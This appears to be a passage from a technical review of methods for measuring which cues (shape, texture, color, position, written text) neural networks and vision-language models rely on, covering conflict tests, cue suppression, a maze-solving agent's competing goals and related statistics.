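The number of runs needed to compare two training procedures depends on how small a difference the experimenter wants to detect. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose this number from the acceptable risk of error. By a common approximation, an experimenter needs about 16σ²/d² runs of each procedure for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d, where σ is the standard deviation across runs. With a standard deviation of 0.05, as in Ritter and colleagues' experiment, detecting a difference of 0.05 in shape bias requires 16 runs of each procedure, and detecting a difference of 0.02 requires 100. The approximation assumes roughly bell-shaped variation, so it is unreliable when runs fall into two groups.

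Experiments that measured reward, rather than cue preference, show that small samples of training runs can be misleading. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten training runs that differed only in their random seed. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average performance differed significantly. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, found that one common type of confidence interval is unreliable with fewer than 100 seeds per combination of algorithm and environment.

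A study can provide stronger evidence for a general claim than for any one of its specific results. Brown and Young trained each of their agents only once, but they used many combinations of colors and shapes. Their finding that shape usually outweighs color draws on all of these runs, while the result for the red diamond depends on one.

Nobody can train the largest AI models hundreds of times to find out how much their reliance on each cue varies between runs. A conflict test on such a model therefore supports a claim about that network alone, and its developer would have to repeat the test after retraining, even if only the random seed had changed.

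## What does a mixed or context-dependent response show?

A mixed response shows that neither cue determines the network's answer in every conflict, but the network may still strongly favor one answer on each input. Vision-language models usually do, and their mixed results come from differences between images. The percentage of answers that match each cue also depends on how strongly the test inputs present each cue, so it can change greatly while the network stays the same.

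### Chance on each input or differences between inputs

Suppose a network follows texture on 60% of conflict inputs and shape on the other 40%. On each input, it may have a 60% chance of following texture. Or it may always follow the same cue on a given input, with texture as that cue for 60% of the inputs. A larger test of the same kind would give 60% in both cases.

Repeating the inputs separates the two possibilities. Let p_i be the probability of a texture answer on input i. If the experimenter presents every input twice, the expected share of inputs that get the same answer both times is

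agreement = average of [p_i² + (1 − p_i)²]

If every p_i is 0.6, agreement is 0.36 + 0.16, or 52%. If every p_i is either 0 or 1, agreement is 100%.

Repeating a test with the same input is informative only if the response can vary, as it can with people, game agents that sample each action from their policy's probabilities, and language models that sample their words. An ordinary image classifier always gives the same answer to the same image, so "60% texture" can only mean that it followed texture on 60% of the images.

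A classifier's label probabilities are more informative than its shape bias alone. On images where texture wins, one network might give 51% to the texture label and 49% to the shape label, while another gives 99% and 1%. Both could have the same shape bias, but a slight change to the images could reverse many of the first network's answers.

An experimenter can also try to predict the choice from properties of the input, such as the size of the object. If every input had a 60% chance of a texture answer, the best strategy would be to guess texture every time, which would be right 60% of the time in the long run. Higher accuracy on new inputs therefore shows that the response depends on the input. Lower accuracy doesn't rule this out, since the experimenter may have measured the wrong properties.

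### How cue strength changes the score

The two-cue model can include the strength of each cue. Let a_s and a_t be the strengths with which an image presents shape and texture, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. On a conflict input,

P(texture) = Φ((w_t·a_t − w_s·a_s) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%, and Φ(1) is 84%. The table shows the results for one network with w_t = 1.2, w_s = 1 and σ = 0.5.

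| Texture strength | Shape strength | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 21% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 58% |

This network would seem texture-biased if both cues were at full strength, but clearly shape-biased if texture were at half strength. Wolff and Wolff found a similar switch in an unchanged ResNet-50 when they masked the texture behind the objects. Weakening both cues equally moves the score toward 50%, which could look like a more balanced preference.

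Testing at several strengths solves part of the problem. Applying the inverse of Φ to each percentage gives the quantity inside the outer brackets, which changes linearly with texture strength. For this network, it is 0.4 at full texture strength and −0.8 at half strength. It drops by 1.2 over half a unit of strength, so w_t/σ is 2.4 and w_s/σ is 2.0, which means texture has 1.2 times the weight of shape.

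Testing a cue at several strengths can also distinguish networks that a single conflict test can't. The network with weights of 0.3 on shape and 0.5 on texture gave the texture answer on 84% of conflict inputs, and so did the network with weights of 2.0 and 2.2. With texture at half strength, the first would still give the texture answer 40% of the time, while the second almost never would.

This calculation assumes that the experimenter can measure cue strength and that the weights stay fixed as cue strength changes. The formula contains only the products w_t·a_t and w_s·a_s, so halving a weight has the same effect as halving the strength of its cue. If a network follows texture less often in some images, we can't tell from its answers alone whether texture is weaker in those images or the network gives it less weight.

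### A maze agent that usually reaches the cheese

The same uncertainty applies to a mixed response in one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues trained. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied this agent in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). During training, the cheese could be anywhere in the top right 5-by-5 block of squares. When the cheese was outside that block, the agent went to it in some mazes and toward the top right corner in others. In a few mazes, it reached neither.

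The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. The routes to the cheese and to the corner usually separate at some square, which Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes, then discarded those without a decision square and those with the cheese in its training area. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

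They then tried to predict each outcome from three distances, using logistic regression:

log(P / (1 − P)) = b_0 + b_1·x_1 + b_2·x_2 + b_3·x_3

P is the probability that the agent reaches the cheese, and b_0 to b_3 are constants fitted to the data. The variable x_1 is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square, x_2 is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and x_3 is the straight-line distance between those two points.

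On mazes held out from the fitting, the predictions were correct 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese. Using the distances removed about 38% of the errors made by always guessing cheese. If the agent had the same 71.4% chance of reaching the cheese in every maze, the distances would not have improved the predictions, so the choice depended on the maze.

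The other 17.6% of outcomes may reflect chance or properties of the mazes that the regression left out. Ten runs per maze, unlike one, could separate these explanations. If the agent usually made the same choice in a given maze, better measurements of the maze should improve the predictions. If it often made different choices in the same maze, no prediction could be much better than 82.4%.

All three fitted coefficients were negative, so the agent was less likely to reach the cheese as each distance grew. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most for prediction. Removing it lowered accuracy to 75.9%, whereas removing either of the other two distances lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

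Mini and colleagues also conclude that cheese attracts the agent more when it is visually close, even if walls make the route to it long. An ideal maze solver's choices would normally depend only on the number of steps. The evidence for the effect of visual distance is weaker than the evidence for the effect of steps. When they repeated the regression on 13 agents trained with cheese areas of different sizes, more steps made reaching the cheese less likely for all 13. The coefficient for straight-line distance from the decision square was zero for three of the agents and slightly positive for another.

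### Several goals or one weighting

Mini and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that the agent has several goals, which different contexts activate. Their regression is good evidence against a purely random choice, but it doesn't rule out a single rule that weighs the attraction of the cheese against that of the corner in the same way in every maze. Under such a rule, distance would act like cue strength in the formula for P(texture), and distant cheese would be a weaker cue.

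The regression is a single rule of this kind because it uses the same coefficients for all 5,239 mazes, even if a different goal takes over in some of them. Its success is therefore at least as consistent with the network using one weighting as with it having several goals.

Another result counts somewhat against the simplest version of a single weighting, in which the pulls of the cheese and the corner both fade with distance. If that version were right, the agent should choose the corner more often when the corner is close to the decision square, but that distance alone predicted the outcome no better than always guessing cheese. The corner's pull may not depend on distance, for example if the agent has a habit of moving up and to the right. The measure is also coarse, because cheese would remain the best guess even if a property raised the chance of reaching it from 60% to 85%.

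If the agent uses a single weighting, moving the cheese one step farther away should lower the log-odds, the left-hand side of the regression formula, by the same amount in every maze. If context activates different goals, the effect should depend on the context, and the position of the cheese should hardly matter where the corner goal is active. An experimenter could distinguish these two readings by moving the cheese one step at a time in several kinds of maze and running the agent many times at each position.

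The difference would matter most in unusual mazes. If the agent uses a single weighting, it should go to cheese right next to it in almost any maze, but if some contexts switch off the cheese goal, it could walk straight past. Changing the network's internal activations can weaken its pursuit of the cheese or strengthen its pursuit of the corner, which suggests partly separate mechanisms, although two mechanisms can still feed into one weighting.

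### Confidence on single images

Vision-language models allow a more direct check, because a researcher can ask for a one-letter answer and read the probability of each letter. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* reports these probabilities for three models on the shape-texture images from Geirhos and colleagues. Across the larger set of models in the study, shape bias ranged from about 53% to 74% when the models chose from a list of labels, so their answers were mixed overall. But on single images, the three models gave almost all the probability to one option.

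The losing cue may still have influenced a high-confidence response. A model converts its scores into probabilities with an exponential function, which turns a small relative lead into near certainty when the scores are large. If shape scored 60 and texture 50, shape would receive more than 99.99% of the probability split between the two.

The order of the options is better evidence because the conversion doesn't change it. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, one of the three models, the second-ranked option was something other than the competing cue in 70.7% of cases. The competing cue therefore often ranked below an object that wasn't in the image.

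### Seven conflicts

Gavrikov and colleagues extended the method to seven conflicts and 15 models. They combined photographs from 16 classes so that each cue showed a different object. Three conflicts concerned position, with one photograph to the left of, above or partly in front of another. A fourth put a different photograph in each of the red, green and blue channels. A fifth took coarse structure from one photograph and fine detail from another. For the object-text conflict, they wrote a word across a picture.

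The remaining conflict used the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The researchers combined the amplitudes from one photograph with the phases from another.

The models chose among 16 labels in response to the question "Which option best describes the image?" People gave ten answers for each of the same images. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the named cue, among those that matched any cue in the image.

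| Cue | People | Gemma-4-12B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, not right | 51.2 | 72.2 | 47.2 | 53.3 |
| Top, not bottom | 50.5 | 69.1 | 34.8 | 62.3 |
| Foreground, not background | 59.5 | 51.9 | 54.4 | 52.9 |
| Coarse structure, not fine detail | 79.5 | 44.1 | 60.4 | 55.8 |
| Phase, not amplitude | 97.4 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Object, not text | 67.5 | 93.4 | 56.7 | 88.0 |
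| Green, not red or blue | 71.2 | 57.8 | 55.3 | 47.1 |

All 15 models, like people, preferred phase to amplitude and foreground to background, and chose green most often and blue least often. The other preferences varied between models. No model came close to people's preference for coarse structure, and the highest score among them was 61.0%.

Preferences also differed by model size within the same family. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion weights, chose the object over the text 29.4% of the time, while the one with 27 billion weights did so 96.5% of the time. In the InternVL3.5 family, the rate also rose with size, from 39.5% to 95.2%.

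To find out how evenly a model divides its probability on a single image, Gavrikov and colleagues defined a score called cue fairness. They first rescaled the probabilities of the cues in the image so that they summed to 1. For N cues with rescaled probabilities q_c,

fairness = 1 − N / (2(N − 1)) · Σ |q_c − 1/N|

The score is 1 if all cues have equal probability and 0 if one cue has all of it. With two cues, the score is twice the smaller probability. A model that always gave 51% to the left object and 49% to the right one would have a fairness score of 0.98, even though its top answer would always be the left object.

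InternVL3.5-8B chose the object over the text on 56.7% of images, but its probabilities on individual images were, on average, much less evenly split. Its mean fairness on this conflict was 0.33, so the less likely cue received an average of only about 16.5% of the shared probability. For Gemma-4-12B, mean fairness was 0.04, or about 2% for the less likely cue. Fairness was highest on the spatial conflicts, but probabilities there were still far from equal, and fairness varied greatly from image to image.

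A score near 50% can come from a strong preference unrelated to the cues under test. In these images, each pair of classes appears equally often in both arrangements, so a model that always named a dog rather than a chair, wherever they appeared, would choose the left object half the time. Predicting the answers from the two classes as well as their positions would reveal such a preference.

The human and model percentages mean different things. Each model gave one fixed answer per image, while the human figures combine answers from many people. If half of them always chose the left object and half always chose the right one, the result would be 50%, although nobody was undecided. Comparing each person's answers with one another would distinguish this case from one in which each person chose the left object half the time.

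### What a different question can change

A vision-language model's preference also depends on how the question is worded. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* describes prompts that asked models to identify the shape or the texture in an image. The researchers also used a language model to search for more effective prompts. In InternVL-Chat 1.1, shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% across the prompts, with little change in how often the model named either cue. Because the search used the test images, the range might be smaller on new images.

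Instructions also changed people's answers only partly. People still had a shape bias of about 70% when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore shape. In the same 2024 study of models, prompts had less effect when coarse structure conflicted with fine detail. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, the share of coarse-structure answers ranged from 32.9% to 38.6% across prompts.

The seven-conflict experiment gave a wider range of results. Gavrikov and colleagues searched for the best prompt for each cue and tested it on object classes not used in the search. They also trained "steering tokens", 32 lists of numbers that enter the model's vision component alongside the image, without changing the model's weights. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-9B chose each target cue, in percent.

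| Target cue | Neutral question | Best prompt | Steering tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right half | 46.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Written word | 12.0 | 98.5 | 97.7 |
| Background | 47.1 | 63.2 | 97.3 |
| Fine detail | 44.2 | 58.2 | 87.4 |
| Green channel | 47.1 | 48.8 | 86.2 |
| Red channel | 32.6 | 33.0 | 44.7 |
| Blue channel | 20.3 | 29.0 | 29.7 |
| Amplitude | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Under the neutral question, the model usually chose the competing cue over the written word, but it almost always named the word when prompted to. The word's low initial score therefore reflected the model's default choice, not an inability to read the word. The targeted prompt may not have changed this default. A question like "Which option best describes the left half of the image?" has a correct answer, while the neutral question has none, so a targeted prompt tests what a model can report more than which cue it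 uses by default.

Amplitude differs because neither prompts nor steering tokens made the model follow it. Averaged across all models, asking for the amplitude cue raised the share of all answers that matched it from 0.3% to only 2.2%, while the share that matched neither cue rose from 4.1% to 28.6%. The prompt mostly disrupted recognition, which the preference score doesn't show.

Gavrikov and colleagues suggest that prompts fail when the cue is hard to decode from the model's activations. Simple classifiers identified the photographs in the color channels with at most 49% accuracy, far below their accuracy on the left-right conflict. Steering tokens can succeed where prompts fail because they change how the model processes the image itself. The high scores in the last column therefore reflect the model's behavior with the added tokens and are only weak evidence of its original preference.

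Showing the models examples instead of describing the target cue almost never made them follow it. Each model saw five images with answers that matched the cue. Gemma-4-E4B chose the bottom object 95.4% of the time whether the examples pointed to the top or the bottom, compared with 51.1% under the neutral question. When the examples pointed to the written word, the models often explained this rule correctly but followed it in only 3% to 35% of cases.

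### Measuring weights with small conflicts

Researchers who study human depth perception use a method that avoids large conflicts between cues. People judge depth from several cues, such as surface texture, motion and the difference between the two eyes' images. *Measurement and Modeling of Depth Cue Combination* (Landy, Maloney and colleagues, 1995) proposes that people average the depths that these cues indicate, giving more weight to the more reliable cues.

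If the cues' errors are independent and normally distributed, the most accurate way to average the cues is to weight each one in proportion to 1 divided by the variance of its error. For example, if motion has a typical error of 1 cm and texture one of 2 cm, the best weights are 0.8 for motion and 0.2 for texture. If poor viewing conditions raise motion's error to 2 cm, the best weights become 0.5 each. So a response that changes with context can come from sensible use of unreliable information, without any change of goal.

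A large conflict could also change the weights by making one cue seem faulty. If a cue disagrees with the rest by more than it ever does in natural scenes, it is probably faulty, and a sensible system would reduce its weight or ignore it. Landy and colleagues compare this to a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the most extreme values. An experiment with large conflicts might then measure how people handle a faulty cue instead of how they combine cues in ordinary scenes.

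They therefore recommend perturbation analysis, which changes one cue by a small amount. Suppose motion indicates a depth d and texture a slightly different depth d + Δ. The experimenter finds an object with fully consistent cues that appears equally deep and records its depth, d′. The weight of texture is

w_texture = (d′ − d) / Δ

In one experiment, people compared simulated half-cylinders that were covered in spots and rocked back and forth. Motion indicated a depth of 6.6 cm, while the depth indicated by texture varied from 4.4 to 8.8 cm. The matching depth rose linearly with the texture depth, and the slope of 0.46 is the weight given to texture. When texture indicated 7.7 cm, this weight implies a matching depth of about 7.1 cm, between the depths indicated by the two cues. When the researchers made a cue less reliable, for example by randomly varying the shapes of the spots, its weight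 fell.

The evidence that large conflicts change the weights is mixed. Landy, Maloney and Young set out to test this in *Psychophysical estimation of the human depth combination rule*, and their initial data on texture and motion fitted a weighted average. Landy and colleagues report that the weights changed with the size of the conflict in some later experiments but not in others. They also describe a 1986 experiment in which a fixed weighted sum plus noise predicted people's choices well from full agreement to strong conflict. That model has the same form as the formula for P(texture).

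Cue-conflict tests of classifiers usually use only extreme conflicts, such as a cat with elephant skin, which no ordinary photograph shows. The classifier has no label between "cat" and "elephant" to express a compromise, but its scores for the two labels vary gradually. An experimenter could start with a photograph whose shape and texture match, alter the texture slightly, and divide the change in the difference between the scores by the size of the alteration. Repeating this with larger alterations would show whether the weight of texture stays the same as the conflict grows.

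In the two-cue model, texture has the same weight whether the cues nearly agree or conflict. Changing the texture cue t from 1 to 0.9 lowers the evidence by 0.1·w_t, and changing it from 1 to −1 lowers the evidence by 2·w_t. A real network might instead give shape a weight of 0.7 and texture 0.3 when the cues nearly agree, but 0.4 and 0.6 when they conflict. It would then follow texture on most conflict images, even though shape had more than twice texture's weight on ordinary photographs.

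## Does the cue that wins a conflict also carry the network's ordinary decisions?

A cue can win nearly every conflict even though the network would classify ordinary inputs just as well without it. The usual conflict images suggest that the standard ResNet-50 relies on texture, but tests that remove one cue at a time suggest that it relies on shape or texture depending on how the experimenter removes the cue.

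In the two-cue model, the gap between preference and reliance depends on the noise level, σ. The table shows the network from the cue-strength example, with w_t = 1.2 and w_s = 1, at three values of σ.

| σ | Matched: correct | Conflict: texture answers | Texture removed: correct | Shape removed: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.5 | over 99.99% | 66% | 97.7% | 99.2% |
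| 1 | 98.6% | 58% | 84.1% | 88.5% |

With very little noise, the network follows texture in almost every conflict, yet removing texture does not measurably reduce accuracy because shape is enough. With more noise, the conflict results move toward an even split, and removing either cue reduces accuracy more. How strongly a network prefers a cue in conflicts is therefore a poor guide to how much it relies on that cue.

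The two tests do agree on which cue matters more. Without texture, the model's accuracy is Φ(w_s/σ), and without shape it is Φ(w_t/σ), so removing the cue with the larger weight always lowers accuracy more. This holds only if the removal is complete and the conflict images present both cues at their ordinary strength. If the conflict and suppression tests rank the cues differently in a real network, one of these conditions has probably failed, or the network doesn't combine cues by a fixed weighted sum.

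### Accuracy without texture, shape or color

Burgert and colleagues found such a disagreement when they suppressed one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy each network kept.

For texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths areas of similar color but mostly preserves strong edges. For color, they converted the photographs to gray. For shape, they cut each photograph into a grid of squares and shuffled them. A 3-by-3 grid, with squares about 75 pixels wide, breaks up the layout of the whole object, which they call global shape. A 6-by-6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, also cuts through the object's parts, which they call local shape.

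The test used 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 everyday categories. Twenty people saw each photograph in only one version, for 200 milliseconds, and then chose a written category name or "not clear". The table shows accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
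| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased toward texture. CLIP's results were the closest to those of people.

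This conclusion depends on what counts as shape. The standard ResNet-50 lost slightly less from the 3-by-3 shuffle than from the bilateral filter, so it relied little on the layout of the whole object. It lost much more when the squares shrank from 75 to 37 pixels. Structures of that size include an eye with its surroundings or the rim of a wheel, but could also include a large patch of patterned fur.

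The losses were probably smaller than usual because most of the photographs were those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and such photographs are likely to contain several strong cues. On ImageNet's full set of 1,000 classes, a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy per class without texture and 24% without local shape. Removing local shape reduced accuracy more than removing texture did in 88% of the classes. The exceptions included zebra, corn and spider's web, for which accuracy depended unusually little on local shape.

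### Edges that the shuffle adds

Shuffling squares also adds straight edges where they meet. Burgert and colleagues checked how much these edges matter by drawing the grid lines from a shuffled photograph onto the intact original. The table compares the accuracy each network kept, in percent, when only the lines were added and when the squares were shuffled.

| Network | Lines, 4 × 4 | Shuffle, 4 × 4 | Lines, 8 × 8 | Shuffle, 8 × 8 |
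|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 81 | 55 | 54 | 7 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 87 | 84 | 55 | 34 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 96 | 86 | 91 | 35 |

The shuffle always did more damage than the lines, so the added edges don't explain the whole effect. But on the 8-by-8 grid, the lines alone accounted for about half of the standard ResNet-50's loss, even though every part of the object was still in place. On the 4-by-4 grid, they accounted for most of the loss in the ResNet-50 with newer training. The lines also interrupt some contours, so some of this damage comes from disrupting shape.

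The newer networks' resilience is similarly ambiguous. Many of them were trained with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another. Burgert and colleagues list it for eight of their 12 networks. Those eight kept between 44% and 76% of their accuracy without local shape, while the other four kept between 22% and 42%. The training recipes differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of CutMix.

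If CutMix helps, familiarity with block edges isn't the whole reason, because newer training hardly improved the ResNet-50's accuracy with only the 8-by-8 lines. CutMix may also teach a network to recognize an object from a fragment. Either effect could improve accuracy on shuffled images without making the network depend less on shape in ordinary ones. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that suppression can resemble the alterations used in training, which can distort the results.

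### Medical and satellite images

Texture and color matter more in some other fields. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on five medical and five satellite datasets and compared them with networks for ordinary photographs. Since the datasets have different numbers of classes, they rescaled each result:

retained accuracy = (A_suppressed − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing. A network that does no better than guessing after suppression scores 0, and one that loses no accuracy scores 1.

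Removing color greatly reduced accuracy on all the medical datasets except a set of chest X-rays, which have no color to remove. Doctors also use color to judge skin lesions and stained tissue. Smoothing away texture substantially reduced accuracy on all five satellite datasets, probably because farmland and housing look more like repeating patterns than like objects with an outline.

Pretraining on ImageNet shifted the satellite results somewhat toward shape. The architecture was the same throughout, so these differences must come from the images and the training.

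### Equal damage to the categories

Burgert and colleagues' comparison of shape with texture assumes that shuffling and smoothing are equally severe. Jiang and colleagues reply that the loss in accuracy depends both on how much the network relies on a cue and on how much useful information the alteration destroys, so a harsh alteration of a minor cue can reduce accuracy more than a mild alteration of a major one.

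This can reverse the ranking in the two-cue model. With the same weights as before and σ = 1, removing all the texture leaves 84.1% accuracy and removing all the shape leaves 88.5%, so the network relies more on texture. But if the filter removes only half of the texture while the shuffle removes four fifths of the shape, accuracy is 94.5% with the weakened texture and 91.9% with the weakened shape, which makes shape appear more important.

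Burgert and colleagues' measurements suggest a similar imbalance. The bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, as scored by fine detail, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape, as scored by contours. However, these percentages are not in the same unit. Jiang and colleagues show that shifting a picture by five pixels greatly lowers its shape score, even though the object is just as recognizable.

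They therefore propose the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), which estimates how much an alteration blurs the distinctions between categories. The calculation has four steps.

1. A fixed formula describes each unaltered photograph by its detail at several scales and positions, without a neural network.
2. Two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis and linear discriminant analysis, find the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories.
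3. The altered photographs go through exactly the same calculation, so both versions have a position in the same space.
4. The spread between categories, divided by the spread within them, gives a separability score J for each version.

The index is then

SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_original

For example, if J falls from 4 to 3, the SDI is 0.25, so the alteration removed a quarter of the measured separability. An experimenter can vary the strength of two alterations and compare a network's accuracy under each at similar SDI values.

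Jiang and colleagues did this for five convolutional networks. At similar SDI values, suppressing texture reduced accuracy more than suppressing shape did in all five. The researchers conclude that these networks rely more on texture, at least under the alterations they used.

### Calibration or a change of method

The alterations also differed from those in the comparison with people. Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur instead of the bilateral filter, and grid distortion instead of shuffled squares. Grid distortion bends the picture smoothly, so it doesn't create false edges or mix pieces of the object with the background.

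Before matching by SDI, they also tested one representative strength of each alteration. The table shows the percentage of its accuracy that each convolutional network kept.

| Network | Gaussian blur | Grid distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.1 | 72.3 |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4 | 74.5 |
| EfficientNet | 75.5 | 72.7 |
| InceptionV3 | 66.5 | 70.0 |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0 | 72.1 |

Even without calibration, four of the five networks lost more from the texture alteration, so the new alterations at these strengths were enough to reverse the order. SDI matching changed the order only for EfficientNet, but it also showed that the result holds over a range of strengths.

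Replacing the shuffled squares probably mattered more than adopting the new blur. When Burgert and colleagues repeated their tests across datasets, using Gaussian blur to suppress texture and rotated squares to suppress shape, the results resembled their original ones. ResNet-50's scores also differ more between the two shape tests than between the two texture tests. Its accuracy without texture was 80% with the bilateral filter and 64% with blur, while its accuracy without shape was 28% with the 6-by-6 shuffle and 72% with distortion. The two groups scored their networks differently, so these gaps are approximate.

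Grid distortion may also damage the structures that the standard ResNet-50 uses less than shuffling does. It moves an eye and changes its outline but usually keeps it next to the same patch of face, while a shuffle can cut the eye in half. Calculating SDI for the original shuffle and bilateral filter would show how much of the disagreement is due to unequal damage.

SDI could mismeasure the damage. Jiang and colleagues fitted its reference space to the same 800 photographs used to compute the original separability score and kept as many as 512 components, so the fit may partly reflect accidental features of individual photographs. Any alteration that moves contours could then lower the score even if the category remained obvious. This would overstate the damage from distortion and make blur look worse by comparison. Three other measures of separation gave broadly similar trends, but a different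 description of the images would be a stronger check.

Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence that the method affects the result in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*. To remove texture, they repeatedly spread color along edges but not across them, until each region was nearly smooth. To remove shape, they divided the picture into 32 irregular cells and filled each with a random piece of the same picture. The table compares the percentage of accuracy kept in the three studies.

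| Study and network | Texture removal | Kept | Shape removal | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgert and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Bilateral filter | 80 | Shuffled squares, 6 × 6 | 28 |
| Jiang and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Gaussian blur | 64 | Grid distortion | 72 |
| Heinert and colleagues, ResNet-101 | Smoothing along edges | 33 | Irregular cells | 86 |

The irregular cells average about 40 pixels across, close to the width of the squares in the 6-by-6 shuffle, but the first network kept 28% of its accuracy and the last kept 86%. The networks, photographs and scoring differ, but Heinert and colleagues found large gaps even when they kept all three the same. Across their 43 classifiers, average accuracy was 85% with irregular cells, 69% with an 8-by-8 grid of shuffled squares, and 34% with shuffled diamonds of about the same size as those squares.

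The shape of the cells also determines whether the suppression test agrees with the conflict test. Heinert and colleagues ranked the classifiers by a shape score based on suppression and compared this ranking with the one from the Geirhos images. The rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse, was 0.91 with irregular cells, 0.27 with squares and −0.30 with diamonds. They chose irregular cells after a comparison that included these correlations, so the 0.91 isn't independent confirmation of the conflict test.

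These rankings compare networks with one another. Even a correlation of 1 would show only that networks with more shape answers in conflicts also had higher shape scores under suppression, not that any of them relies more on shape than on texture.

### Toy images where either cue is enough

The ICML position paper *CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) argues that much of the disagreement comes from flawed images. Conflict images put texture in the background, and images meant to suppress a cue keep traces of it. Kayyam therefore compared both methods on simple 28-by-28-pixel images.

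Every training picture showed either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots. Size and position varied at random, so neither gave the answer away. A network could solve the task perfectly from shape alone or texture alone. Kayyam trained four kinds of network ten times each on 5,000 pictures, without augmentation:

- a convolutional network
- a vision transformer
- a multilayer perceptron, which has no built-in assumption that neighboring pixels belong together
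- a convolutional network with sparse activations, meaning that only some of its internal units could be active at once

All the networks were almost perfectly accurate when the cues agreed. When Kayyam swapped the textures, accuracy on shape fell sharply because the networks followed texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. The conflict and suppression tests therefore ranked the cues in the same order, as they do in the two-cue model.

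The suppression result may be biased toward texture, because the texture-only pictures contained far more texture than the training pictures. In training, the stripes or dots covered only the object, but Kayyam filled the whole picture with them to remove the outline completely. Kayyam points out that removing shape while keeping texture is much harder than the reverse, because any patch of texture with a visible border also has a shape.

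Kayyam also claims that texture bias comes mainly from architecture, and that more data or augmentation won't fix it. Convolutional filters cover small areas, and pooling, which merges neighboring results, discards exact positions. The sparse network provides some support for this claim, since it followed shape more often without any change to the data. But this improvement disappeared on handwritten digits and clothing pictures with added textures.

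The multilayer perceptron is evidence against the claim. It has neither small filters nor pooling, yet it did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so convolution isn't necessary for this result. Kayyam notes that any reliance on texture in such a network must come from the data. Stripes and dots may be easier to learn than a square and a circle of varying size.

Larger experiments also show that training data can change how a fixed architecture behaves. Geirhos and colleagues' ResNet-50 developed a strong shape preference after training on randomly repainted photographs, and Burgert and colleagues' ResNet-50 networks depended on different cues in different fields. Kayyam replies that such training changes behavior but leaves the underlying mechanism intact, so the bias returns when conditions change. The toy experiment can't test this because none of its networks had such training.

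A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, tested whether convolutional networks use the arrangement of an object's parts. They trained a network limited to small windows of the picture, froze it, and passed its features to a second network that could combine them across the whole picture. They then scrambled the positions of the features instead of the pixels, which avoids creating false edges in the picture.

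Scrambling hurt performance greatly on sketches, less on ImageNet and least on a collection of animal photographs. The effect also varied widely across ImageNet classes, which kept between 5% and 91% of their original score with windows of 11 by 11 pixels. Zebras and brain coral were among the least affected, and water towers and horse carts among the most. When Farahat and colleagues scrambled only neighboring features, the damage was much smaller, so the loss came mainly from the changed layout.

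Convolutional networks can therefore learn how parts fit together, and they do so more when texture isn't enough. But the arrangements they learned were intermediate in size. Even for sketches, enlarging the windows beyond 47 by 47 pixels, about 4% of the picture, helped little. Farahat and colleagues found no evidence that the networks captured the shape of whole objects.

The dispute between Kayyam and Burgert and colleagues is therefore partly about definitions. In the abstract of the position paper, Kayyam attributes most evidence of shape bias to local fragments of objects. Burgert and colleagues call such fragments local shape, and also found that the standard ResNet-50 depended little on global shape. Both accounts fit a network that recognizes a dog by its nose and ears, largely regardless of where they are.

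### Errors caused by unfamiliar images

Suppression seems closer to ordinary recognition than a conflict test because it doesn't add a second object's cue. But shuffled, smoothed and masked photographs are also out-of-distribution, meaning that the training data did not contain images of that kind. As with silhouettes and edge drawings, a network's errors on them may come from unfamiliarity rather than the missing cue.

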